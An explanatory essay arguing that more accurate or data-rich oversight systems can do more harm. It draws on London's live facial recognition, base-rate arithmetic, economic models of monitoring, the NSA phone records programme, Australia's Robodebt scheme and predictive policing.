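# When more data makes an oversight system more dangerous

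## How can an oversight system become more accurate and do more harm?

An oversight system is a combination of people, rules and tools that monitors a group and flags some of its members or their actions for a response. Tax offices use such systems to monitor returns, banks use them for payments, police forces for streets, and AI companies for users' conversations with their models. The operator runs the system and decides what to look for and how to respond to what it flags.

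An oversight system can make fewer mistakes per person and still do more harm. More data or better software is the usual response to complaints about mistakes, and it often reduces them. But the operator may then use the system far more often, or the harm may have come from correctly identifying the people the operator was looking for.

### Flags, errors and base rates

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) runs a live facial recognition system, which the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. A camera captures faces in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers. The software compares these with the numbers for people on a watchlist and scores the likeness. If a score reaches a preset threshold, the system alerts officers, who look at both pictures and decide what to do. Otherwise, the system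 deletes the passer-by's numbers at once.

An alert is a correct hit if it flags someone the police are looking for and a false alarm if it flags anyone else. A missed case is a wanted person who walks past without setting off an alert. One false alarm occurred near London Bridge station in February 2024, when the software matched Shaun Thompson, a youth volunteer, to his brother, who was on bail. Holgate and Farbey recount that officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

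An oversight system becomes more accurate when it misses fewer of the cases its operator is looking for and flags fewer others. For a secret police force, finding a dissident on its list counts as a correct hit, just as finding a burglar does.

An operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. As Policing Insight explains, a low threshold catches more threats but produces more false alarms, and a high threshold does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better data or software.

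How far an operator can trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of the watched group that the operator is actually looking for. Call the base rate b, the share of wanted people that the system flags h, and the share of everyone else that it flags f. The proportion of flags that are correct is then bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). When b is tiny, most flagged people are innocent even if f is small. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, written about the screening of airline passenger records, describes the usual mistake. People hear that a system errs 1% of the time and conclude that a flagged person is 99% likely to be a terrorist. With 100 terrorists in a city of a million, the real figure is about 1%. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that doctors avoid mass screening for rare diseases for the same reason.

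Police have run into this repeatedly with facial recognition. Fortune (2018) reported that cameras at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff produced 2,470 possible matches, of which 173 were right. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the Met's cameras saw 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch objects that the Met divides false alarms by all the faces seen, which gives an error rate of 0.08%, when dividing by alerts gives 87.5%. Both figures are correct, but an officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the second, because the first measures a passer-by's risk of a false alarm. In a British Transport Police trial at London stations, the cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*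 (2026). The trial's error rate was under 0.001% of faces scanned, even though its only alert was wrong.

### A better camera, used more often

The numbers in this example are invented. A camera system scans 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people. Version one finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Version two finds 99 and wrongly flags 0.01%. The last column shows what happens if the operator is pleased with version two and scans a hundred times as many faces, and the share of wanted people stays the same.

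| | Version one | Version two | Version two, used 100 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Correct hits | 80 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | under 1% | about 50% | about 50% |

People who ask for better data usually have in mind the step from version one to version two, and the presumption in its favour is strong. Version two troubles 9,900 fewer innocent people and catches 19 more wanted ones. The alternative to a good system is usually some other method, which may be an officer's hunch. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer, in *Other People's Papers*, argues that filtering can give police more relevant information and less irrelevant information, and that access to such data can limit their discretion, spread enforcement more fairly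 and clear people wrongly accused. On good images, according to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), facial recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the cameras with 962 arrests in a year, over a quarter of them for people involved in violence against women and girls. It also reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Anyone who thinks that better data will do harm in a particular case should be able to explain how.

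A more accurate system can do more harm by leading operators to run more searches. As the table's last column shows, version two cuts the number of flags officers check for each wanted person they find from about 126 to two. Operators tend to search more when each success takes less work. Slobogin (2016), in *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, a review of Bambauer's work, distinguishes the hit rate, which is the chance that a search finds what it is after, from the hassle rate, which is the chance that an innocent person is searched. In his illustration, an officer has a study suggesting that a search of any of a group of dormitory rooms would probably succeed. The officer picks ten rooms at random and promises to search no others. The study supplies the high hit rate, but only the promise keeps the hassle rate low, and version two comes with no such promise.

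If each scan has a chance q of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n scans is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, a relation that *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to surveillance at scale. At version two's rate of 0.01%, a commuter who passes the cameras a hundred times has about a 1% chance of a false alarm, the same risk as a single pass under version one. This calculation assumes that scans are independent, which understates the risk for some people. A man who sets off the alert because he looks like his wanted brother will probably set it off again.

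In London, live facial recognition has become both more accurate and more heavily used, though this doesn't show that the accuracy led to the heavier use. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a report by a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the cameras gone, counts three deployments in 2020, none in 2021, six in 2022, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. Over the same period, the false share of alerts fell from 87.5% to 0.56%, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The starting figure matches the seven false alerts out of eight at Oxford Circus, so it seems to rest on very few alerts. In the October 2025 release that reported its ten false alerts, the Met said it would build on this success by "scaling up". The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 290 deployments by mid-October,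 more than in the whole of 2025.

Deployments also grew for reasons other than accuracy. The pandemic held the early numbers down, and the Met justified doubling deployments in 2025 by citing a £260 million budget gap and the loss of 1,400 officers, SE Londoner reports. A force short of officers might have bought a less accurate system too, but it is hard to imagine it running 290 deployments a year if seven in eight alerts were false.

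London also differs from the invented example in that false alarms have stayed rare. The Met's 2026 record shows 17 in nine and a half months, roughly double the rate in the year to September 2025 but still tiny compared with the number of faces scanned. The number of people found, however, has grown. The cameras led to eight arrests in 2022, according to Computer Weekly, and now lead to around a thousand a year. The case for or against the London system therefore depends increasingly on its correct matches.

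### Thieves and protesters

If the wanted people in the example are thieves, each correct hit prevents some harm, and version two is better than version one in every respect. Even the hundredfold expansion may then be worthwhile, since it produces 9,900 hits along with 10,000 false alarms, but much depends on what a false alarm involves. The Metropolitan Police says that officers spoke to six of the ten people falsely flagged, each for under five minutes, and never stopped the other four, whereas Thompson's stop lasted half an hour.

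The wanted people could instead be protesters whom a government wants to frighten or lock up. The search is then illegitimate, meaning the operator has no rightful claim to find the people it is looking for, and every correct hit is a harm. Total harm is the number of false alarms times the harm of each, plus the number of correct hits times the harm of each. The second product is negative when the search is for thieves, because hits do good, but when it is for protesters the product is positive and increases with accuracy.

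Even here, the more accurate version is not always worse. In a single use, it finds 19 more protesters and spares about 9,900 passers-by. If each false alarm takes five minutes, the passers-by save about 825 hours in total, or about 43 hours for each extra protester found. Counting only time lost, version two does more harm if the government holds each protester for more than two days. If the government jails everyone the cameras flag without checking, version two does far less harm, because version one would jail about 9,900 more bystanders. But if the government uses version two a hundred times as often, it clearly does more harm, because it raises as many false alarms as version one did in a single use and finds 9,900 protesters instead of 80.

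Version one's errors also gave the protesters some crude protection, because few governments can spare the staff to investigate 126 flags for each person they want. More accurate software removes that protection without adding another safeguard.

Police can point facial recognition at a different group with little more than a different watchlist. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites research on its use to suppress political opposition. In London, Garbett records, the Met's Commissioner told the Assembly in November 2025 that the force had not yet used the cameras at a protest and that he worried about the effect on protesters' rights. But he would not rule out using them at a violent protest likely to draw many wanted people. That same month, Biometric Update reports, police used live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at the Welsh port of Holyhead, with the same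 threshold setting that the Met uses on high streets and a watchlist of up to 4,868 people. The system raised no incorrect alerts, but that doesn't show whether the watchlist was a proper one.

In *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Gerchick and Cagle (2024) argue that the technology is dangerous if it is inaccurate and would also be dangerous if it were perfect, because governments could then track people precisely to a protest or a doctor's office. They conclude that governments should stop using it. But a perfect system would also find rapists, so to support that conclusion they would also need to show that the bad searches would outweigh the good ones or that no law could allow the good searches while preventing the bad.

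Most real searches are harder to classify than the two in the example. Bambauer, who defended filtered data in the earlier article, warns in *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) that highly accurate digital searches "imperil society precisely because they detect crime too well". For example, legislators set some penalties when police caught few offenders, and nobody meant those penalties to apply to all of them. The Met has publicised the arrest of a 36-year-old woman who had failed to appear in court over an assault in 2004, when, by Garbett's estimate, she was probably 15. The match was correct and the warrant was real, but people will disagree about whether the arrest made London better.

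Correct hits can do harm even without police or ill will. Health insurance works by pooling people at high risk with people at low risk. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) observe in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that as insurers get better at telling these groups apart, the pools for people with complex conditions become smaller and sicker, until some cannot afford the premium. These people are priced out because the insurer assessed their risk correctly, when an error would have left them covered.

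### Four meanings of "more data"

The example varied only accuracy per case and reach, meaning how many people, places and occasions the system covers. Reach grows when the police add deployments or install fixed cameras, as the Met planned to do in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). "More data" can also mean linkage, the joining of separate records about one person, or retention, how long the operator keeps them. An operator can change any of these four without the others, and the dangers differ.

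Linking records can make innocent facts look suspicious. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a hypothetical program that links a purchase of fertiliser, a purchase of a large truck and an email to a Lebanese address. An agent sees the flag, pulls the person's bank records, shopping, web history and contacts, and learns that he is a farmer who had asked his uncle for advice. The linked records caused the false alarm, and the agent cleared it by searching through even more of the farmer's private life. Linking records can also reveal who people are after their names have been removed, and Sparrow and Hatherley note that this can take surprisingly little data.

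How long an operator keeps faces affects whom it can target. The Met deletes each unmatched face immediately, so it can find only people who were already on the list when they walked past. An operator that keeps the faces can add a name next year and look up where that person was last spring. Desai (2014) argues that this backward-looking surveillance massively expands a government's power to investigate people's associations and deter them from associating. Keeping faces longer has this effect even if the system becomes no more accurate, and a system can score well on every test while its archive grows.

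More data or better accuracy can cause harm in several ways. The extra data may be poor, so that the operator flags more of the wrong people while trusting the flags more. An overseer who sees everything may no longer be able to make believable promises or threats, and the people being watched may behave worse as a result. Records may pass to a new owner, a new government or an invading army that uses them for other purposes, as happened with population registers in wartime. People who think they are being watched may give up lawful speech, reading or company (a chilling effect). A few people may gain control over others that courts, elections and rivals can no longer limit. Keeping the data in one large store also gives a thief or a corrupt insider a single place to look.

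## In theory, can an overseer do worse by knowing more?

A lone decision maker with fixed aims never expects to do worse by having more information, because they can ignore what they learn. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in 1951. He showed that if random noise is added to a source of evidence, every decision maker, whatever their aims, expects to do at least as well with the original as with the noisy version.

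Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a customs officer is deciding which ships to search. One ship in ten carries contraband, a search costs 20 and a find is worth 100. Without further information, each search loses 10 on average, so the officer searches no ships. Then an informant starts flagging 80% of the smugglers' ships and 10% of the others. Out of every 100 ships, the informant flags 17, of which eight carry contraband, and searching those 17 gains 800 − 340 = 460. If the informant had been guessing, the officer could have ignored the flags and been no worse off.

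Blackwell's guarantee holds on average, so a particular tip can still mislead. It also depends on conditions that oversight systems often break. The informant's existence must not change how the smugglers behave. The officer must handle information competently and be able to ignore it when that is the better policy. For the public to gain as well, the officer must share the public's goals. If more information does harm on average, at least one of these conditions has failed.

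### Why watching usually helps

Overseers often welcome a reaction from the people they watch, since smugglers who hear about the informant may give up smuggling. Economists study such reactions with models of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees a worker's output, which depends on both effort and luck, but can't see the effort. A flat wage gives the worker no reason to try, while a wage tied to output means that bad luck can lower the pay of a worker who dislikes risk. The best contract is a compromise, and both sides lose something by it. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman whose effort the owner can't see puts in half as much effort as he would if the owner could see it.

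Holmstrom then asked when a further signal would improve the contract. Let x be output, y the signal and a the worker's effort. The signal is worthless if the joint density of x and y can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a), because y then adds nothing to what x already reveals about effort. In every other case the employer can write a contract that leaves both sides better off, however noisy the signal. The owner of the machine, for instance, gains by finding out which component broke, because he can then pay more when the fault was outside the repairman's control, which protects the repairman from blame for bad luck.

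Economists call this the informativeness principle and, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, consider it the most robust result in their work on hidden effort. It is a good reason to presume that an overseer should look. But Holmstrom assumed that the signal was free and pointed out that its value, though positive, could be negligible. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe conditions in which the gains from greater precision fall towards zero. Holmstrom's model also gives a reason to collect less, because even a very small chance of a check can make the worker try if the employer can check effort exactly and impose heavy penalties.

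The most important assumption for oversight is that the employer decides in advance how it will respond to every possible signal, and then sticks to that plan. A police force or a government department seldom makes such a commitment, and without one, more information can leave the overseer worse off.

### When an overseer should look away

An overseer who knows too much may be unable to carry out a threat. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that making it easier for a principal to learn about an agent's performance can weaken the agent's incentives, because the agent has less reason to believe the principal's threats.

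Suppose a worker values her job at 50 and avoiding effort at 10, and effort cuts the chance that her project fails from 50% to 10%. Her employer sees only whether the project fails, and dismisses her if it does, because failure suggests a lack of talent. Effort therefore saves her an expected 20, which is more than the 10 she would gain by avoiding it, so she works. Now suppose the employer can see her talent directly. It will keep her if she is talented and dismiss her if she isn't, whatever happens to the project. Effort no longer protects her job, so she stops trying. The employer would like to promise in advance to dismiss her after a failure, but it won't want to keep that promise once it knows she is talented.

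This argument applies when the overseer values the people it watches and has to decide whether to keep them. It is much weaker for a tax office, which loses nothing by fining a talented evader. A written rule can also restore the threat if the overseer cannot easily waive it.

Giving an overseer more information can also lead the people being overseen to hide what they know. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguished between seeing what an expert does and seeing how it turns out. In an example that fits his model, a fund manager must choose between shares and bonds. There is a 50% chance of a boom, and shares are the right choice in a boom and bonds otherwise. Half of managers are good. A good manager always recognises a coming boom but can only guess when none is coming, and a bad manager always guesses. Managers don't know which kind they are, and they care only about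 how good the investor thinks they are.

If managers followed their own judgement and the investor saw both the choice and the market, the investor would put these chances on a manager's being good:

| | Boom | No boom |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bought shares | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager bought bonds | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying shares never looks worse than buying bonds, and in a boom it looks much better. So even a manager who privately expects no boom would buy shares. Managers therefore end up making the same choice whatever they think. They are right half the time, and the investor learns nothing about which managers are good.

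If the investor sees only whether the choice was right, the chance that the manager is good rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 2/5 after a failure. The manager then does best by being right as often as possible, so she follows her own judgement and is right 5/8 of the time. The investor gets better decisions and learns more about the manager by looking at less.

This kind of conformity arises only when one choice is a much better sign of ability than the other. In Prat's example, it disappears if good managers are right at least three-quarters of the time when no boom is coming. The investor then does better by seeing everything. Watching actions is also safer when the overseer can reliably see results, because a manager who copies the fashionable choice risks being visibly wrong. Prat notes that pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, have done worse than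 mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

Fox and Van Weelden found in *Costly transparency* that seeing the consequences of an expert's choices can also lower the principal's welfare when some errors do more harm than others. For example, an inspector whose reputation depends on being right may pass every bridge because nearly all bridges are sound, even though the public would rather the inspector close several sound bridges than miss one that is about to fall.

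Once the manager has made her choice, Prat's investor always gains by looking at it, so a promise not to look is hard to keep. He would do best by looking in secret, because the manager would still use her judgement and he would have the extra information too. An overseer who can watch undetected therefore avoids the problem, at least until somebody finds out. To make a promise not to look believable, an overseer needs a stronger safeguard than good intentions, such as deleting the data or never collecting it.

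### Agencies with aims of their own

Crémer's employer and Prat's investor harm only themselves by knowing too much, so they have good reason to limit what they observe. An agency that watches on the public's behalf may gain from knowing more while the public loses. Dragu (2011), in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, modelled an antiterrorist agency and a terrorist organisation that respond to each other. In his model, weaker privacy protection need not make people safer from terrorism, yet the agency always wants less privacy, even when the reduction makes attacks more likely.

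The mechanism is easier to follow in a related game about free speech, in Dragu's *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention* (2017). Restrictions on speech make attacks harder to prepare, so the terrorists do less. With fewer plots to find, the agency gets less for its effort and cuts back too. The agency is better off, because it faces a weaker opponent and puts in less effort. Whether the public is safer depends on whether the terrorists or the agency cut back more.

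A made-up example shows how security can fall. The chance of an attack is t(1 − s), where t is the terrorists' activity and s is the agency's effort. An attack is a gain of 1 for the terrorists and a loss of 1 for the agency. Effort costs the agency s²/8, and activity costs the terrorists t²/2. When each side responds best to the other, t is 0.2, s is 0.8 and the chance of an attack is 4%. If a new law doubles the terrorists' costs, their activity falls to 0.17, but the agency's effort falls to 0.67, and the chance of an attack rises to 5.6%. The agency still supports the law because its combined loss from attacks and effort drops from 0.12 to 0.11.

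The result reverses if the law also makes the agency's own work much cheaper. In this example, a saving of more than about a fifth would bring the chance of an attack back below 4%. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a surveillance power mainly frightens plotters or mainly makes them easier to find, which is what bulk data is supposed to do. The agency's saving is also a benefit if the money goes to something useful. Dragu's argument does show that an agency's wish for more data is poor evidence that the data would make anyone safer, since the agency would want it either way.

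Legal limits can even help an agency's own mission. Dragu and Polborn (2014), in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism*, added a third party, the communities in which terrorists have roots. Members of these communities can report suspicions and discourage recruits, but they are less willing to help a government that treats them harshly. Because much counterterrorism is secret, a government cannot win their help by quietly holding back. They expect it to act in its own interest, and voter pressure gives it more reason to be harsh. In the model, stronger voter pressure can therefore reduce security when the government is free to choose any policy, but increases security when the law sets a known limit. The argument is weaker for surveillance that communities never notice or don't resent. Dragu and Polborn do cite surveys of Muslims in the United States and Britain, in which the perceived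 legitimacy of counterterrorism most influenced people's willingness to help.

### Two experiments on control and privacy

Experimenters have tested some of the reactions these models assume. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) ran a laboratory game in which one player, the agent, had 120 points and could pass any number to the other, the principal, who received double the number passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or require a minimum transfer, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game.

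Most agents passed fewer points when the principal controlled them. Agents who cared only about money would have done the opposite, passing nothing when left free and the minimum when controlled. With a minimum of 5, agents passed about 25 points on average if left free and about 12 if controlled. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23 and 17.5. Control helped the principal only with a minimum of 20, when free agents passed about 17 points and controlled ones about 25. Most of those who reacted badly said that they took the control as a sign of distrust. The principal therefore lost goodwill by imposing a minimum, and only the highest minimum secured enough points to make up for the loss.

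The experiment is good evidence that control can discourage people, but it doesn't show how they react to being watched. The minimum restricted what agents could do without giving the principal any new information about them. The players were also anonymous strangers with no ongoing relationship, playing for small sums. In a later version of the game, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides, so perceived unfairness seems to matter as well as control itself. These results give little reason to expect a fraudster to become more dishonest because a bank monitors payments.

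Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) tested how observation affected workers in a huge mobile phone factory in southern China. The factory floor was open so that managers could see every line. Students working there undercover found that the workers knew faster ways of doing many tasks. The workers used these methods when no manager was near and went back to the official ones when a manager approached, because explaining them was more trouble than hiding them. Bernstein then had curtains hung around four randomly chosen lines and compared them over five months with lines that stayed open. Output of defect-free units per hour rose by 10% to 15% on the curtained lines.

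The managers still had the production figures but could no longer see how workers produced the phones. The experiment therefore fits Prat's distinction between actions and results fairly well, though the workers were trying to avoid trouble rather than look clever. The finding is stronger evidence than a laboratory game because the workers were doing their real jobs for months. But it rests on four lines in one factory, where the workers knew improvements that the rules forbade and anyone could count good and bad phones at the end of the line. Privacy would be riskier in a job where shortcuts cause damage that nobody can measure until much later. The curtains also enclosed whole teams, so workers could still see their teammates.

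### A small chance of misuse

Some of the worst outcomes need no subtle reaction from the watched. A system can work exactly as its builders hoped until someone turns it against the public. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let B be the benefit of a system in proper use, M the harm it does if someone misuses it, and q the chance that this happens. The expected value of the system is then

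(1 − q)B − qM.

A small system has a benefit of 100 and a misuse harm of 1,000. A large one, with more data on more people, has a benefit of 120 and a misuse harm of 10,000.

| Chance of misuse (q) | Value of small system | Value of large system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 109.9 |
| 0.22% | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| 1% | 89 | 18.8 |
| 2% | 78 | −82.4 |

The large system gains 20 more than the small one when all goes well and loses 9,000 more when it doesn't. It is the better choice only if 20(1 − q) is greater than 9,000q, so q must be below about 0.22%, or one in 450. At a 1% chance of misuse, both systems are still better than nothing, but the small one is worth nearly five times as much.

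So far q has been the same for both systems. A larger dataset is also a bigger prize for a thief, a corrupt official or a would-be autocrat, so q may rise with size. If B, M and q all depend on the size of the system, the value of adding a little more data is

(1 − q)B′ − qM′ − q′(B + M),

where the dashes mark how fast each quantity grows. The first term is the extra benefit and the second is the extra harm from a given risk of misuse. The third is the cost of making misuse more likely, and it applies to everything the system already holds. If the small system has a q of 0.1%, the large one is no longer worth building once its own q passes about 0.21%. Doubling the risk uses up nearly the whole gain.

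These results depend heavily on the assumption that M grows ten times while B grows by a fifth. If M grew only in line with B, from 1,000 to 1,200, the large system would be better at any q below about 9%. The original assumption is plausible where the first data collected provides most of the benefit and complete coverage lets a government control a whole population. It is much less plausible for a bank adding a second year of payment records. M should also count only the harm that the existing system makes possible, because a dictator who could build the same database within months gains little by inheriting one.

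Nobody can measure q to the precision that the example calls for. *How the NSA Threatens National Security* (Schneier, 2014) lists episodes in which American officials abused surveillance or would have abused today's data, from Hoover's FBI and McCarthy to the Occupy movement. The list shows that q isn't zero, but it can't give a rate, because nobody has a matching list of the systems that officials never abused and because successful abuse often stays secret. Even a record with no misuse would have to cover about 1,350 comparable systems, each observed for its whole life, to give 95% confidence that q is below 0.22%. A system's lifespan also matters, since a risk of 0.01% a year adds up to more than 0.22% in a little over two decades.

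A planner who doesn't know q can still have reason to prefer the small system. The model's value is linear in q, so only the average of her estimates, weighted by probability, matters, and a high estimate can raise that average a lot even if it is unlikely. Suppose she is fairly sure that q is 0.01% but thinks it might be 2%. She should choose the small system if she gives the higher figure more than about an 11% chance.

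The same reasoning can favour the large system if it also has a small chance of preventing something terrible. A 0.1% chance of averting a harm of 100,000 adds 100 to its benefit, five times its original advantage, and that chance is as hard to estimate as q. Anyone who multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous harm to argue for one side must let the other side do the same. Judging whether a particular safeguard, such as a shorter retention period, would lower q or M is usually easier than estimating either one.

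## When does more data fail to improve accuracy?

Blackwell's guarantee assumes that a decision maker can ignore information that doesn't help. Operators often can't tell which information to ignore. They may mistake a coincidence for a clue, or learn from records that mainly show where the police have already looked. Extra data can then fail to improve a system's accuracy, or even reduce it.

### Searching for rare events

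Suppose an agency has files on ten past attackers, with 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each. The facts have nothing to do with terrorism, and each is true of half the population. The chance that all ten attackers match on a given fact is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512, so the agency should expect about two such matches. If it buys more data and has 100,000 facts about each attacker, it should expect about 195. Each match would look like a perfect clue but wouldn't help find the next attacker. Files on more attackers would instead reduce the number of coincidences. With 30 attackers, the chance that all of them match on a given fact falls to about one in 540 million.

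The core argument of *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) is that counterterrorism agencies, unlike banks and shops, have few past cases to learn from. Jonas was an IBM data scientist, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They criticized predictive data mining, which searches everyone's records for patterns that might reveal unknown suspects, but accepted analysis that starts from a known suspect and follows the links to other people. Card companies build their fraud models from many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and terrorists plan each one differently. An agency without a pattern could flag anything unusual instead, but terrorists could avoid being flagged by acting as normally as possible.

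Even a good pattern for identifying terrorists would produce mostly false alarms, because terrorists are so rare. Marketers have the same problem, since over 90% of the people they target as likely customers never buy. But a wasted letter costs about a dollar, while a false lead in a terrorism case takes up investigators' time and exposes an innocent person to surveillance.

Jonas and Harper's main example is a search that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, ran soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Asher looked for people in America with traits that he thought suggested ties to terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 people on it, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper's better objection to the search is that Asher already knew who had attacked and how, and a search for the traits of known attackers will naturally find some of them.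 They also object that more than 99% of the people on the list were not hijackers. This objection is weak, because about one person in 240 on the list was a hijacker, against roughly one in 16 million in the whole population, and the FBI could have investigated 1,200 people.

Jonas and Harper (2006) argue that before the September 11 attacks, the agencies mainly needed to follow the leads they had. The CIA and FBI already knew of two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Al-Hazmi's name was in the San Diego phone book, and the wider group shared addresses, phone numbers and even a frequent-flyer number. Following those links would also have required data, so the argument is stronger against searching without a suspect than against collecting data. Taipale (2007) defended predictive tools before a US Senate committee, arguing that good design could reconcile them with privacy.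 Good design can limit the damage from false leads, but it can't make up for the lack of past attacks for these tools to learn from.

### The phone records programme

After September 11, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said, and the NSA kept them for five years. Once an official had approved a suspicious number, analysts could look up every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and so on for up to three steps, which they called hops.

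The programme is an imperfect test of Jonas and Harper's argument, because each search started from a suspect. It is a better test of whether collecting nearly everyone's records helps much more than requesting only suspects' records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, examined this with access to classified files. Intelligence agencies had listed 54 counterterrorism successes for two surveillance powers, and PCLOB (2014) found that 12 involved the phone records. It sorted those 12 by how the records had helped, placing some in more than one category.

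| How the records helped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Ranking leads in urgent investigations | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Showing that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The one newly identified suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and wasn't planning an attack. PCLOB thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, because his number was already linked to open investigations. Officials also often cited Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but the NSA had discovered it by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier it was already watching. The phone records later gave the FBI a number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom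 it already knew about.

PCLOB found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. The 12 cases came from the government's own list of the programme's successes, so they probably don't understate its value. But PCLOB accepted that intelligence accumulates and that a tool can be valuable without supplying the decisive clue. Ruling out American contacts also saves investigators time. According to *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*, the board split three to two on key findings about the programme's value.

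Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which the NSA requested only records connected to particular targets. The NSA still received more than 434 million call records in 2018, some of them duplicates, covering over 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB's 2020 report on the new programme. FCW, a trade publication, reported that the government had only 11 targets that year, which works out at about 1.7 million numbers per target. The new programme cost more than $100 million over three years, and PCLOB members noted that errors in the data kept recurring despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them. The NSA had stopped using the programme by the time of the report.

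### Errors from joining records

Following links from one contact to the next can multiply mistakes. If a phone company wrongly lists a pizzeria among a suspect's contacts, the next hop brings in all the pizzeria's customers. Nojeim, a critic quoted by FCW, said that in the NSA's programme a single bad record on the first hop could produce a huge number of bad records on the second.

Correct records can also produce false conclusions when an operator joins them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Department of Human Services set out to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11 by comparing the income people had reported with tax office data (The New Daily, 2023). According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the public inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which treats pay as if it had arrived evenly over the period.

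Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income while she claims benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The department sends her a debt notice, although her tax record and her own reports are both right.

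The department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry. The scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging until November 2019. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. According to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government later cut every debt based on averaging to zero. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which is more than the department had claimed people owed.

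The right extra data, payroll records for each fortnight, would have prevented the mistake. The department could also have kept the data it had and treated a mismatch as a reason to ask the employer, instead of as proof of a debt.

### Police records that confirm themselves

An operator's past decisions can shape the data it learns from. Police find more crime where they patrol, and software trained on their records may then send them back to the same places. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with a forecasting algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors of such software. They estimated where drug users lived in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests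 in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records and noted where it would have sent officers on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, they assumed officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas rose increasingly above its forecasts for everywhere else.

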